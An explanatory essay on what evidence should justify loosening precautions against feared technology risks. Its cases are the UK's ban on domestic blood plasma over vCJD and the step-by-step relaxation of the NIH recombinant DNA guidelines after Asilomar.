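# What Evidence Should Justify Relaxing or Retiring a Precaution Against a Feared Technology Risk

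## What does relaxing a precaution mean, and on what grounds is it done?

Governments, laboratories and companies often restrict a technology before anyone knows how dangerous it is. Later they have to decide whether to loosen the restriction and what evidence would justify that. Biologists faced this decision after the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms), and AI companies face it now with the safeguards on their models.

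In 1999, in a similar case from medicine, the UK government banned the use of British blood plasma in making medicines. Three years earlier, doctors had identified variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), a fatal brain disease that people caught mostly by eating beef from cattle with "mad cow disease", and nobody knew how many blood donors were silently carrying it. Fifteen years after the ban, the feared epidemic had not come. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee warned in *After the storm* (2014) that "no evidence of harm is not the same as evidence of no harm". The biochemist David Brown, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to new report from the Science and Technology Committee*, looked at the same record and thought the response should match the current threat.

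### Relaxing, retiring and two ways to be wrong

A precaution is a restriction or safeguard that people impose against a feared harm before they know the size of the risk. Relaxing it means making it less strict, and retiring it means ending it. British regulators have so far relaxed the ban on UK plasma product by product. They allowed the plasma in immunoglobulins (antibody medicines) in 2021 and in albumin (a blood protein given to patients with burns or liver disease) in 2023. Most recently, in July 2026, they approved it for five more medicines, according to *MHRA Approves UK-Donor Plasma for Five Additional Plasma-Derived Medicines* (2026), a notice from AABB, an association of blood banks.

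Declining to add a new protection differs from relaxing an existing one. In 2014 the committee complained that ministers had grown less cautious, mainly because they had not adopted new devices such as filters that remove prions, the misfolded proteins that cause vCJD. Ministers replied in the Department of Health's *Government response to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee* (2014) that they had not relaxed any of the measures in place since the late 1990s. They were right by the definition above, whether or not they should have adopted the filters.

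Premature relaxation means loosening a precaution while the danger it guards against is still real. With plasma, that would mean giving patients a fatal disease and not finding out for years. The three people who fell ill after transfusions from infected donors did so six to eight years later. Overdue relaxation means keeping a precaution after the evidence no longer supports it, which also harms people. While the ban was in force, the National Health Service had to import its plasma and reserve scarce immunoglobulin for the patients who needed it most. A similar American rule barred an estimated 4.4 million veterans, service members and civilians from giving blood because they had been stationed in Europe, according to AABB (2022). Canada turned away 54,405 donors, more than 26,000 of them regulars. These losses are harder to see than a case of vCJD because they consist of donations that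 were never made.

A regulator can follow good evidence and still relax a precaution too early, because whether the relaxation was premature depends on the danger itself, which may come to light only later. Whether a relaxation was overdue depends instead on what people could have known at the time. How to weigh one error against the other depends mostly on the size of the possible harm.

### The precautionary principle and the duty to review

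The legal idea behind most such restrictions is the precautionary principle. Its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment: where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" for putting off cost-effective measures. The principle has no single agreed definition. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2015), found that most experts do not think it calls for bans or for making a technology's proponents prove safety.

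The fullest official guidance is the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). Under it, officials may invoke the principle only if they have identified a potentially dangerous effect and a scientific evaluation cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. Whether to act is then a political choice that depends on how much risk a society will accept, and doing nothing can be the right answer. Any measure should be proportionate, treat like cases alike, be consistent with existing rules, and be based on an examination of the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. It must also be open to review.

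Under the Commission's review formula, a measure stays in place as long as the data are "incomplete, imprecise or inconclusive" and society considers the risk too high. A measure can therefore lose its precautionary basis either because the science settles the question or because society decides to accept the remaining risk. If the science establishes a serious danger, the restriction continues as an ordinary, evidence-based safety rule. The Commission also ties a measure's provisional status to the growth of knowledge rather than to a set period, so a precaution need not lapse on a fixed date.

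Trade law turns this into an obligation. Under the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, which covers food safety and animal and plant health, a country may not maintain a measure without sufficient scientific evidence. Article 5.7 makes an exception for provisional measures. The WTO's Appellate Body, ruling on a Japanese restriction on farm imports, read four conditions into it:

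- the relevant scientific evidence is insufficient;
- the country bases the measure on such information as there is;
- it seeks the further information needed for a more objective assessment;
- it reviews the measure within a reasonable period.

A country that fails any one of the four is in breach. What counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances, including how hard the missing evidence is to get. But the European Commission considers that tight budgets and political priorities do not excuse long delays.

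The duty to look for evidence matters most here, because a rule that lasts until knowledge improves will last forever if nobody tries to improve it. Some precautions also cut off the evidence that could end them. Once Britain stopped making medicines from its own plasma, there were no new patients from whom anyone could learn how risky those medicines were. One of the few direct records left was a group of 75 people with immune deficiencies who had received British immunoglobulin between 1997 and 2000. None of them developed vCJD, but the group was small.

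The Commission's guidance and Article 5.7 both require review of a precaution, but neither sets an exit condition, meaning an advance statement of what must be shown before a precaution is loosened or ended.

### Who has to prove what

Under the precautionary principle, anyone who wants a restriction needs only reasonable grounds for concern, not proof of harm. The other side does not necessarily have to prove safety. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, consumers in the European Union usually have to demonstrate that a product is dangerous. The exceptions are medicines, pesticides and food additives, whose makers must do the scientific work before selling them. For other products, the Commission allows authorities to shift the burden of proof onto the producer case by case, but not as a general rule.

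Industry objected even to the exceptions. In *The Precautionary Principle*, Hathcock (2000), then a vice president of the Council for Responsible Nutrition, called proof of safety for new foods an impossible demand. He was right if "proof" is taken literally, because no finite set of studies can rule out every harm. But a regulator can ask instead for evidence that the risk is below a stated level, which is weaker than proof but still useful.

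There is a case for leaving the burden of proof with whoever wants a restriction removed. A manufacturer knows its own process, can pay for tests and stands to profit. The case against is that the restriction was provisional from the start, it may have stopped the manufacturer from gathering evidence, and an agency that never has to justify its rule has little reason to reopen it.

The trade agreement divides the burden according to what each side claims. A country that keeps a restriction must explain its reasons when an affected exporter asks. An exporter that claims its region is free of a disease must show that it is and is likely to remain so. An exporter that claims its own safeguards protect people just as well must demonstrate that objectively and let the importing country inspect and test.

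Britain divided responsibility in a similar way. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, its medicines regulator, ran the review that opened the way for immunoglobulins. Each manufacturer then had to submit a risk assessment for its own product, with evidence of how well its process removes prions. This arrangement seems better. Whoever keeps a rule should justify and review it, and anyone who claims that the danger has gone, or that something else now deals with it, should provide evidence. If the evidence remains inconclusive, the Commission's guidance keeps the restriction in place, while Article 5.7 does so only if the country is still seeking information and reviewing its rule.

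### Four grounds for relaxing a precaution

People who agree that a precaution should go may have quite different reasons, and the reasons call for different evidence.

| Ground | Evidence it needs | Are people as safe as the precaution was meant to make them? |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard is smaller than feared | Measurements of the hazard itself, preferably where the precaution was not protecting anyone | Yes |
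| Another protection now does the work | Tests of that protection, and reason to expect it to stay in place | Yes |
| The precaution does not work, or costs more than it saves | An estimate of the harm it prevents, set against its costs | No; someone decides to accept the risk |
| Others do not follow it, so keeping it alone achieves little | Facts about what others do, and how much of the danger one party can still prevent | No; the danger remains |

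The case for British plasma drew on three of these at once, which is one reason it was hard to argue about.

The main evidence that the hazard was smaller than feared is the number of vCJD cases. A 2010 model predicted a possible second wave of about ten cases a year in the 2020s. The MHRA's *Use of UK plasma for the manufacture of albumins and vCJD risk* (2023) compares this prediction with what happened. After 2012, the first year without deaths, the UK had one more case in 2013 and one in 2016, bringing the total to 178. This is good evidence because the plasma ban cannot explain why there were so few cases. Most of these people caught the disease from food, and the exposure came largely before 1999.

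The clean record of blood transfusion is weaker evidence. Britain has found no transmission by transfusion since 1999, when its blood services also began filtering white blood cells out of donated blood (leucodepletion). Either a small hazard or an effective filter could explain that record. Researchers had also found signs of possible silent carriers, with abnormal prion protein in 16 of 32,441 stored appendixes, or about one person in 2,000. A later survey found seven more positives among people thought never to have been exposed, so either the protein is often harmless or exposure lasted longer than anyone had assumed.

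The European Union's disease agency, the ECDC, weighed this record differently from the British. Its report *The risk of variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease transmission via blood* (2021), published six months after the ban on British immunoglobulin ended, pointed out that no reliable blood test existed and suggested that member states might keep UK plasma products out until they had data on each product. Patients first received the new medicines in March 2025, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *First anniversary of UK-derived plasma medicines* (2026) gives 3,286 as the number treated in the first year. The disease develops too slowly for these patients' experience to settle the question soon.

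The claim that another protection has made a precaution unnecessary depends on evidence about that protection, in this case filtering and manufacturing, rather than about the disease. In 2014 the Chief Medical Officer told the committee that leucodepletion, which filters white cells from blood, probably removed about 40 percent of prion infectivity. In the model in the MHRA's *Critical risk assessment report* (2021), it cut the risk of infection by a factor of about five. Those are different quantities, but the gap between them suggests that nobody knew the filter's effect precisely. Manufacturing matters more. Makers of albumin reported that their processes reduce prions by between 5.7 and 12.7 logs, where each log is a factor of ten, so even the lowest figure means a reduction by a factor of about 500,000. These figures come from laboratory models that differ from firm to firm, and the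 firm with the lowest figure reached it by adding together the reductions from two steps, one of which it had not previously counted.

Relaxing a precaution on this ground makes safety depend on keeping the other safeguards. The regulator's expert advisers accepted UK plasma on condition that leucodepletion, the exclusion of high-risk donors and the tracing of donations all continued. If a later government dropped leucodepletion because no cases had appeared, it would remove one of the protections that had justified lifting the ban.

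The MHRA also compared the number of vCJD cases that might result with the number the authorities had already accepted for transfused plasma. Under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, the model produced 24 cases. It assumed that 30,000 patients would be treated for at least 33 years with 1,000 grams of immunoglobulin a year, about three times the average dose in England and Northern Ireland. For transfused plasma, the authorities had accepted a worst case of 15 cases over fifty years when they stopped importing plasma for children and some other patients in 2019. Their best estimate then was one or two extra cases over fifty years, or one death for every 5.2 million units transfused.

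That trade is defensible, especially when the alternative is a shortage of medicines that patients need, and overall health may well improve. But it accepts some added risk of vCJD in return for other benefits. Removing a precaution that does nothing is a special case, because it leaves nobody worse off, though people remain exposed to a danger from which they only seemed to be protected. Andrew Miller, who chaired the Commons committee, suspected that by 2014 policy already owed more to "economic prudence" than to precaution, as reported in Technology Networks' *UK government must do more to reduce risk of vCJD infection*. In the Department of Health's reply, ministers wrote that any new technology had to be effective, practicable and proportionate in cost, but maintained that they were still applying the precautionary principle.

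Two easily confused arguments for relaxing a precaution appeal to the fact that others have dropped it. The first treats their decisions as evidence about the hazard. By 2023 Ireland, Australia and the United States had dropped their rules against blood donors who had lived in Britain, and Thomas (2023), in *Safety profile of plasma for fractionation donated in the United Kingdom*, counted five national reviews that found no additional risk. These are weaker evidence than five independent reviews would be, because the American regulator, the FDA (2022), relied on British risk models, although it checked them itself. The second argument is that a precaution achieves nothing once others have abandoned it. This fails for blood, because a British rule protects British patients whatever other countries decide.

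The case for relaxing a precaution because others will take the risk anyway is stronger when the danger crosses borders or a competitor can supply the same thing. If one laboratory refuses an experiment with a dangerous virus and another goes ahead, the refusal may prevent very little. The relevant measure is then the marginal risk, which is the risk an action adds to what would exist anyway. Anyone who relies on this argument has to show that the others are doing something as dangerous and that holding back would not influence them. Even if both are true, the public will still face the danger that prompted the precaution.

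## How were the recombinant DNA rules loosened after Asilomar?

American biologists began restricting recombinant DNA research in 1974, before anyone knew whether it was dangerous. The restrictions hardly changed until the end of 1978, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, began loosening them every few months. By July 1981 it had exempted the most common experiments. Most of the later debate is about why the first loosening took so long.

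### What biologists feared

A bacterium carries small loops of DNA, called plasmids, alongside its chromosome. To make recombinant DNA, a researcher takes a plasmid out, cuts it open with an enzyme and mixes it with similarly cut DNA from another organism. Some of the loops close again with a piece of the foreign DNA inside. The researcher puts one of these loops into a bacterium, which copies the loop each time it divides. The NIH official Bernard Talbot pointed out in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983) that the foreign piece usually amounts to one gene or less, among thousands of bacterial genes.

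The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into this bacterium. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, phoned him to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. Two years later Herbert Boyer told a conference that he and Stanley Cohen had joined plasmids carrying resistance to two different antibiotics. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), someone in the room called out that biologists could now combine any DNA.

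In July 1974, Berg and a group of colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment, though they could cite no case of harm. One kind might give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viruses. The signatories also asked NIH to write guidelines and called for an international meeting.

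### The Asilomar agreement

About 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They agreed that most of the work should resume with safeguards and that some experiments should wait. Only four or five voted against the final statement. One was James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter but now wanted the pause to end without detailed restrictions. Cohen protested that he could not support a text whose wording he had not seen.

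The organisers wrote the agreement as a starting position. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) said that "the standards of protection should be greater at the beginning" and should change as methods improved and assessments of the risks shifted. It sorted experiments into four levels of risk, from minimal to high, and matched each to a level of containment. The organisers called these assignments interim and expected to revise them upward or downward. They proposed annual workshops to reassess the danger and called for urgent research on whether laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory, about which little was known.

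The Asilomar participants had agreed in advance that the rules should change with the evidence, but not on what result would justify lowering a containment level. An exit condition would have had to specify that result.

### The 1976 Guidelines

The NIH Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, or RAC, met for the first time the day after the conference. It spent most of 1975 turning the agreement into detailed rules. Donald Fredrickson, who had become NIH director that summer, issued them on 23 June 1976. He later described the committee's task as "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure". At first, the rules bound only researchers with NIH money, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies chose to comply.

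The Guidelines set four levels of physical containment:

- P1 was an ordinary microbiology laboratory, with work on open benches.
- P2 added limited access, a ban on pipetting by mouth, and safety cabinets for procedures that throw droplets into the air.
- P3 required a separate area with air flowing inward, and all open handling of the organisms took place in cabinets.
- P4 was a sealed facility of the kind built for the most dangerous germs. Researchers worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets and showered on the way out.

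A second set of levels concerned the bacteria. Researchers mostly used K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not usually settle in the human bowel. K-12 with approved plasmids or viruses counted as EK1. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the bacteria or the plasmids further, for example by making the bacteria sensitive to bile or dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature. They then had to show in laboratory tests that the foreign DNA would rarely survive outside the lab. EK3 required tests in animals or people to show the same result. Every experiment had both a P level and an EK level, so that one barrier could make up for a failure in the other.

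NIH banned six classes of experiment. Researchers could not use DNA from the more dangerous pathogens or from certain tumour viruses, clone genes for potent toxins, make plant diseases worse, or spread drug resistance to microbes that do not acquire it naturally if that could compromise treatment. They also could not release recombinant organisms into the environment or grow more than ten litres of a culture known to make a harmful product, although the RAC could grant exceptions to the ten-litre limit.

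Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist and one of the Asilomar organisers, summarised the principles in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977). She wrote that containment should start high and come down only when there was "substantial relevant information" to support a change. NIH was to review the rules at least once a year.

### Two and a half years without a change

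NIH chose guidelines over binding regulations partly because guidelines would be easier to revise, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. But the guidelines stood "practically frozen" for two and a half years, according to Fredrickson in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. He thought they clearly needed revision within six months. The scientists who wrote them had taken too little advice from experts on infection, who better understood how unlikely K-12, a lab strain of *E. coli*, was to cause an epidemic.

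The RAC began redrafting the rules in January 1977. A workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, brought in the missing specialists in June, and NIH published a complete rewrite for comment in September. NIH held a two-day public hearing in December, then more meetings on animal viruses and plant diseases. It issued a second proposal, 136 pages long, in July 1978 and mailed it to more than 2,500 people. Its parent department, the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, held another hearing in September. The new rules took effect on 2 January 1979.

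Legal and political matters, rather than biology, took up much of this time. An environmental law required federal agencies to study the effects of major actions in advance, and NIH took until October 1977 to finish its study, a type normally written for dams and highways. In May 1977, Friends of the Earth sued to stop all recombinant research, and a second plaintiff sued to stop the polyoma experiments, which NIH had planned in order to measure the risk. Members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills, but none passed.

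European scientists pressed for faster change. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how the European Molecular Biology Organization, a scientists' association, argued that the American rules for viral DNA were too strict. Its secretary, John Tooze, came to the December 1977 hearing, where Americans heard that Europeans were already doing studies that the US rules blocked. French authorities, for instance, let researchers clone fragments of adenovirus, a cause of respiratory infections, at P3, while the American rules required P4.

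Tooze's testimony could support two of the grounds for relaxing a precaution. He told Americans that others were going ahead regardless, which is not evidence of safety. But he also proposed that virologists from both continents examine the hazard, and they did so in Ascot, England, in January 1978. They concluded that cloning viral DNA was no riskier than working with the virus itself, and usually less risky. NIH put most of their recommendations into the revision, part of what the historian Susan Wright has called an American drive to reduce containment.

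### Loosening in steps, 1979 to 1982

The January 1979 rules lowered containment for most experiments and exempted those that seemed least hazardous. They also shifted the burden of proof to whoever wanted special precautions, according to Cassata and de Chadarevian. Talbot thought the most important change may have been a procedure for amending the rules. Anyone could propose an amendment, and NIH had to publish it at least 30 days before a RAC meeting. The committee discussed the proposal and the public's comments in open session and voted, and then the NIH director made the final decision.

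The RAC changed too. It had begun with 14 members, all scientists, and added two laymen in 1976. It now had 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes, the environment or public health. The power to appoint members passed from the NIH director to the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare. Local biosafety committees, which oversaw the research at each institution, had to include at least two outsiders to represent the surrounding community. Fredrickson had doubts about lay members on the RAC but came to think they had eased the political tension.

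After that NIH amended the rules about every three months. For the Congressional Research Service, Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, listed the main republications:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for many K-12 experiments, the strain used in about 80 percent of studies; many researchers now had to notify only their local committee |
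| November 1980 | Lower containment for work in additional host cells, and simpler notification |
| July 1981 | Exemption for K-12 and a few other hosts, after a request from representatives of the local committees |
| April 1982 | A reorganised version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

In a "shotgun" experiment, a biologist looks for a gene by breaking up all of an animal's DNA, putting the fragments into K-12 and searching the resulting bacteria. In 1976, doing this with primate DNA required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 strain for approval, so biologists had to use specially weakened (EK2) bacteria in one of the country's few P4 laboratories. Once a bacterial line had proved free of harmful genes, work with it could move to P2 with ordinary K-12.

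The 1979 rules eased the requirements for K-12 considerably, and the 1980 versions went further. From July 1981 the experiment was exempt, so within five years its rules had gone from nearly the strictest available to none. In the 2002 edition of its guidelines, NIH still only recommended the lowest level of containment for exempt K-12 work, an ordinary laboratory with open benches.

### The attempt to make the rules voluntary

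By 1980 some people, including several of the scientists who had organised Asilomar, wanted to abolish the RAC and its supporting office and turn the remaining rules into a voluntary code. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, and Allan Campbell, who had also attended the conference, put a version of this proposal to the RAC in April 1981. Their version would have kept the list of prohibited experiments, lowered physical containment for most other experiments, and removed all penalties for breaking the rules.

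A working group under the biologist Susan Gottesman rejected the voluntary code that summer. In the autumn the RAC nevertheless published a modified version of Baltimore's plan, which replaced the prohibitions with warnings against cloning toxin genes and spreading drug resistance. Gottesman published an alternative that kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and still required advance approval for certain experiments. The RAC chose her version by 17 votes to 3 in February 1982, and NIH issued it in April.

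The case for a voluntary code was that nobody had found any hazard that the penalties would prevent, despite years of work in many laboratories. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the RAC, explains the case against it in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. Fredrickson and the committee's new chairman, former congressman Ray Thornton, wanted to loosen the rules further but keep a body that could advise scientists and reassure the public and politicians.

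There were practical reasons to keep the NIH rules mandatory. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a halt to P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied the danger. The board, which included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor, heard more than 75 hours of testimony and then recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH rules with a few additions. Several other towns made the NIH rules compulsory. If NIH had made the rules optional, those towns would have had a reason to write stricter ones.

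NIH also used its penalties after Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried in 1980, without authorisation, to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA. It found that he had broken both its Guidelines and the federal rules protecting human subjects, and it restricted his grants. The human-subject rules would have covered his case even if the Guidelines had been voluntary, so the case only modestly supports keeping them mandatory. But it does show that a technology's riskiest uses may come later than the uses its first rules were written for.

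### Environmental release and the later RAC

NIH moved more slowly on outdoor releases, where researchers could not rely on weakened bacteria for safety because the organisms were designed to survive. From 1978 the director could grant exceptions to the ban on these releases. According to the *Historical Overview of Nucleic Acid Biotechnology*, a National Research Council account of the years to 1989, NIH approved field tests of modified maize, tomatoes and tobacco, but nobody carried them out. It then approved a test of bacteria from which scientists at Berkeley had deleted a gene that helps ice form on plants. In 1984 a federal court blocked the test because the RAC had not adequately considered its environmental effects, and an appeals court upheld that part of the ruling. In 1986 the White House divided responsibility for biotechnology products among the existing regulatory agencies.

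The RAC took up human gene therapy in the mid-1980s and reviewed proposals case by case. In 1996, NIH director Harold Varmus tried to abolish the committee, but scientists and others opposed the move. In 2018, NIH proposed ending the special review of gene therapy trials because other bodies now oversaw them and very few still seemed to need the committee.

### Was the missing procedure the main fault?

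Walters blames the lack of a clear process for revising the 1976 rules more than their strictness, which he thinks was not necessarily excessive given what people knew then. He argues that without such a process, any proposed change could look like a violation of a fixed code. Fredrickson conceded the omission and explained that NIH had wanted to avoid the cumbersome procedures of regulatory agencies, which might have made timely change harder. But opponents made "due process" their main line of attack, and the omission made the rules more rigid.

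The contrast between the years before and after 1979 supports Walters, but the procedure was not the only change. By then infection experts had agreed that K-12 was harmless, Congress had lost interest in legislating, and the RAC had members from outside science. Even with the procedure in place, Singer complained in early 1979 that the RAC was loosening the rules too slowly and becoming "ponderous". The procedure also did not protect the ice bacteria test, which NIH approved after a public review under the amended rules but a court stopped on environmental grounds. A revision procedure in 1976 would probably have saved months of dispute over how to make changes, but it would not have prevented the environmental study or the lawsuits.

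Walters estimates that Asilomar and the RAC together set recombinant DNA research back by "2 or 3 years at the most". He gives no calculation, and the figure looks high for the field as a whole. The strict period lasted about four and a half years, from the letter of July 1974 to January 1979, so a loss of two or three years would mean research had run at roughly half speed throughout. Yet by 1978 scientists had made bacteria produce the hormones somatostatin and insulin. The estimate is more believable for work on animal viruses, which needed P4 laboratories that few Americans could use.

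The restrictions caused other problems besides lost research time. Fredrickson estimated that recombinant DNA took up at least half of his working time from 1976 to 1978. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg put up a high-containment building that was soon obsolete because the rules had loosened. Fredrickson also thought the restrictions hindered the effort to find out how large the risks were, so the precaution itself caused part of the delay.

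## Did the safety experiments justify loosening the recombinant DNA rules?

When NIH first loosened its rules in January 1979, it had good evidence that *E. coli* K-12 would not start an epidemic. It knew much less about the danger to a single laboratory worker, and very little about other bacteria. The most demanding experiment, which used a mouse virus called polyoma, was published only after the new rules had taken effect.

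A working group at Asilomar had described three ways in which DNA from a plant or animal might do harm once it was inside bacteria, according to Fredrickson:

- the bacteria might use the foreign gene to make something toxic;
- the DNA might make the bacteria more virulent or let them live in new places;
- the DNA might enter the cells of a plant or animal and change them.

For any of these accidents to happen, several things have to go wrong in turn. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), a report for the US Congress, lists the steps: a researcher unknowingly gives a bacterium a hazardous gene, the bacterium escapes, it multiplies and establishes itself somewhere, and it makes something that causes disease. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each calculated assuming the earlier ones have happened, so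 it can't be higher than the probability of the least likely step.

If K-12 cannot establish itself outside the laboratory, it cannot cause accidents that require it to do so. It might still cause others, because bacteria that die within days might harm the person who swallowed them or pass a plasmid to a hardier species before dying.

### Does K-12 survive in the gut and pass on its DNA?

At Asilomar, two British bacteriologists, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, presented experiments that suggested K-12 was unlikely to transfer plasmids to other gut bacteria. The debate moved too fast for participants to make much use of these results.

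From the summer of 1975, NIH paid for tests of the weakened strains. The Naval Biosciences Laboratory simulated accidental spills, the University of Michigan tested survival in mice and in cultures that imitated a mouse's gut, Tufts University ran tests in mice and human volunteers, and the University of Texas studied sewage treatment plants. In 1978, the most expensive year, the contracts cost just over $500,000.

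One of the harshest tests used rats and mice raised without any germs. Bacteria in a healthy gut crowd out newcomers, and researchers worried that illness or antibiotics might remove this protection. Germ-free animals have no competing bacteria and a poorly developed immune system. Researchers tried several times to colonise them with χ1776, a weakened strain of K-12, and failed each time. They found no live χ1776 in the animals' faeces or tissues for up to two months afterwards.

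The results in people were less clear-cut. At Tufts, Stuart Levy found that weakened strains survived in volunteers at higher levels than predicted, and *E. coli* also did better than expected in sewage, in the air and on laboratory benches. Longer survival gave the bacteria more time to pass on their plasmids and showed that the predictions behind the EK2 label were too optimistic, though it did not amount to permanent colonization of the gut.

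The tests of DNA transfer also had a large gap, because by the end of 1979 Levy had not tested transfer to anaerobes, which are bacteria that live without oxygen. *E. coli* makes up only about 1 percent of the bacteria in the human gut, and most of the rest are anaerobes. Nor had anyone tested transfer from a healthy wild strain of *E. coli*, an experiment that specialists at an NIH-sponsored meeting had recommended that August. If even a wild strain had failed to pass on the DNA, there would have been little reason to worry about a weakened one.

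### The Falmouth workshop

The workshop at Falmouth in June 1977 took up the second fear, that foreign DNA might turn K-12 into a germ capable of causing an epidemic. Forty-five specialists in infectious disease and microbiology reviewed the existing evidence. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, they reached three conclusions:

- K-12 does not flourish in the human intestine.
- Nobody had shown that the permitted plasmids spread from K-12 to other *E. coli* in the gut.
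- K-12 did not become harmful even when researchers used standard genetic methods to give it known virulence factors, the traits that help bacteria cause disease.

The last is the most persuasive, because the researchers were trying to make K-12 dangerous. They chose genes that help other bacteria cause disease, whereas a biologist cloning fruit fly DNA would come upon such a gene only by chance. The result also fits what infection specialists knew about disease, which requires many traits working together, so one added gene is unlikely to supply all that K-12 lacks.

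The conclusion about plasmids is weaker. Nobody had shown that the plasmids spread, but that could be because nobody had looked hard enough. The workshop's main finding was about epidemics, so it also did not cover a toxin or hormone that harmed only the person who swallowed the bacteria.

### Could bacteria make something harmful?

In 1977, biologists using recombinant DNA for other purposes unexpectedly found that many animal genes contain stretches, now called introns, that do not code for protein. Animal cells cut these out of the working copy of a gene before they make the protein, but bacteria cannot. A random animal gene in K-12 would therefore usually not produce a working protein, which made "shotgun" experiments look much less dangerous. This protects only against accidents, because a biologist who wants bacteria to make a human protein can give them a version of the gene without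 introns.

In April 1980, a workshop in Pasadena, California, considered bacteria engineered to make human hormones. Newspapers had suggested that escaped *E. coli* with the insulin gene might settle in people's intestines and upset their hormones. The participants calculated how much insulin such bacteria could make in the worst case. They assumed that the new strain replaced all the normal *E. coli* in the gut, that it devoted 30 percent of its protein production to the precursor of insulin, and that the body absorbed every molecule, although the gut absorbs proteins very poorly. The result was 0.6 units a day, about 2 percent of the 25 to 30 units a healthy person makes.

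For several other hormones, the change was less than 10 percent. But under similar assumptions, the bacteria might release about 70 micrograms a day of interferon, a protein that helps the body fight viruses. That was as much as the largest daily dose that cancer patients then received, and nobody knew its long-term effects. The calculations also did not account for the possibility that a human protein made by gut bacteria might provoke the immune system to attack the body's own supply.

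### The polyoma experiments

The third fear was that viral DNA inside bacteria might infect an animal and give it cancer. Mark Israel, Hardy Chan, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin tested this by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into K-12. They reported the results in *Science* in 1979.

The researchers chose polyoma because it gave bacteria the best chance of causing an infection. Mice are its natural host, and injecting a few molecules of its DNA directly into an animal is enough to cause tumours. The researchers also gave the bacteria the virus's complete set of genes, whereas many ordinary experiments would involve only fragments. Because polyoma is not known to cause disease in people, they could test a fully active tumour virus in the species it infects, which would have been impossible with a human virus.

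Live bacteria carrying the viral DNA did not infect any mice. Recombinant DNA tested without the bacteria never caused an infection when it contained a single copy of the viral DNA. When it contained two copies joined end to end, it infected some mice after injection, but it was at least ten million times less infectious than the virus itself. Feeding the material to mice caused no infections, and accidental swallowing is more likely in a laboratory than accidental injection.

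The number of copies matters because polyoma's DNA is a closed loop. To insert it into a plasmid, the researchers had to cut the loop open, and a single copy stays broken at the cut. Two copies joined end to end contain one unbroken set of viral genes across the join, and a mouse cell can occasionally release that set as a working loop.

The faint positive result makes the rest of the experiment more convincing. If every mouse had stayed healthy, a critic could have said the test was too insensitive to detect an infection. The double copies showed that it could detect one, even from extremely weak material. They also showed that cloned viral DNA is not always harmless and identified a particular arrangement that a rule could restrict.

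Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* in December 1979 that the experiments had not shown the work to be safe. They and the research's defenders were partly using different comparisons. Cloned polyoma is far safer than the virus itself, which matters to a virologist who would otherwise handle the virus. But for someone who would never have encountered the virus, it is a new, though very small, source of exposure.

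The experiments also tested only one virus, polyoma. At a RAC meeting, someone proposed repeating them with several others in case polyoma was unusual. The request was reasonable, because the broken loop explains why single copies of polyoma DNA did nothing but is less reassuring about viruses whose DNA is not a loop. The Office of Technology Assessment asked how many more viruses would be enough. There was no agreed answer, because the rules did not state the conditions for relaxing or ending them.

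### A precaution that blocked its own test

The polyoma results appeared in print four years after Asilomar, and much of the delay came from the precautions. The experiment required a P4 laboratory. According to Time's *Leakproof Lab*, NIH had not certified one until it converted a two-storey building at Fort Detrick, the Army's former germ warfare centre in Maryland, for $250,000. The polyoma test was to be the laboratory's first experiment. The lawsuit against it was also pending until March 1978, when the court refused to stop the experiment.

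Fredrickson complained of this obstruction in his memoir. The experiments scientists feared most were often the ones that could show whether the fear was justified. The rules therefore held back evidence that could have led to their removal, as Britain's plasma ban did.

NIH sensibly allowed the dangerous-looking experiment in one very secure place while keeping the ordinary rules strict everywhere else, but it could have done this sooner. The RAC's original charter had stressed the need to study the risks, yet NIH did not propose a formal programme until April 1979, three months after the first loosening. The rules also do not explain why the other evidence was slow to arrive, since neither holding the Falmouth workshop nor calculating the output of insulin required a P4 laboratory.

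### Susan Wright's critique

The historian Susan Wright doubts that the experiments settled the matter. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016), she argues that the controversy ended "not through the resolution of technical problems" but because of pressure from governments, companies, scientists and parts of the public. In her account, scientists and officials treated the narrow Falmouth finding about epidemics as if it covered the other hazards too.

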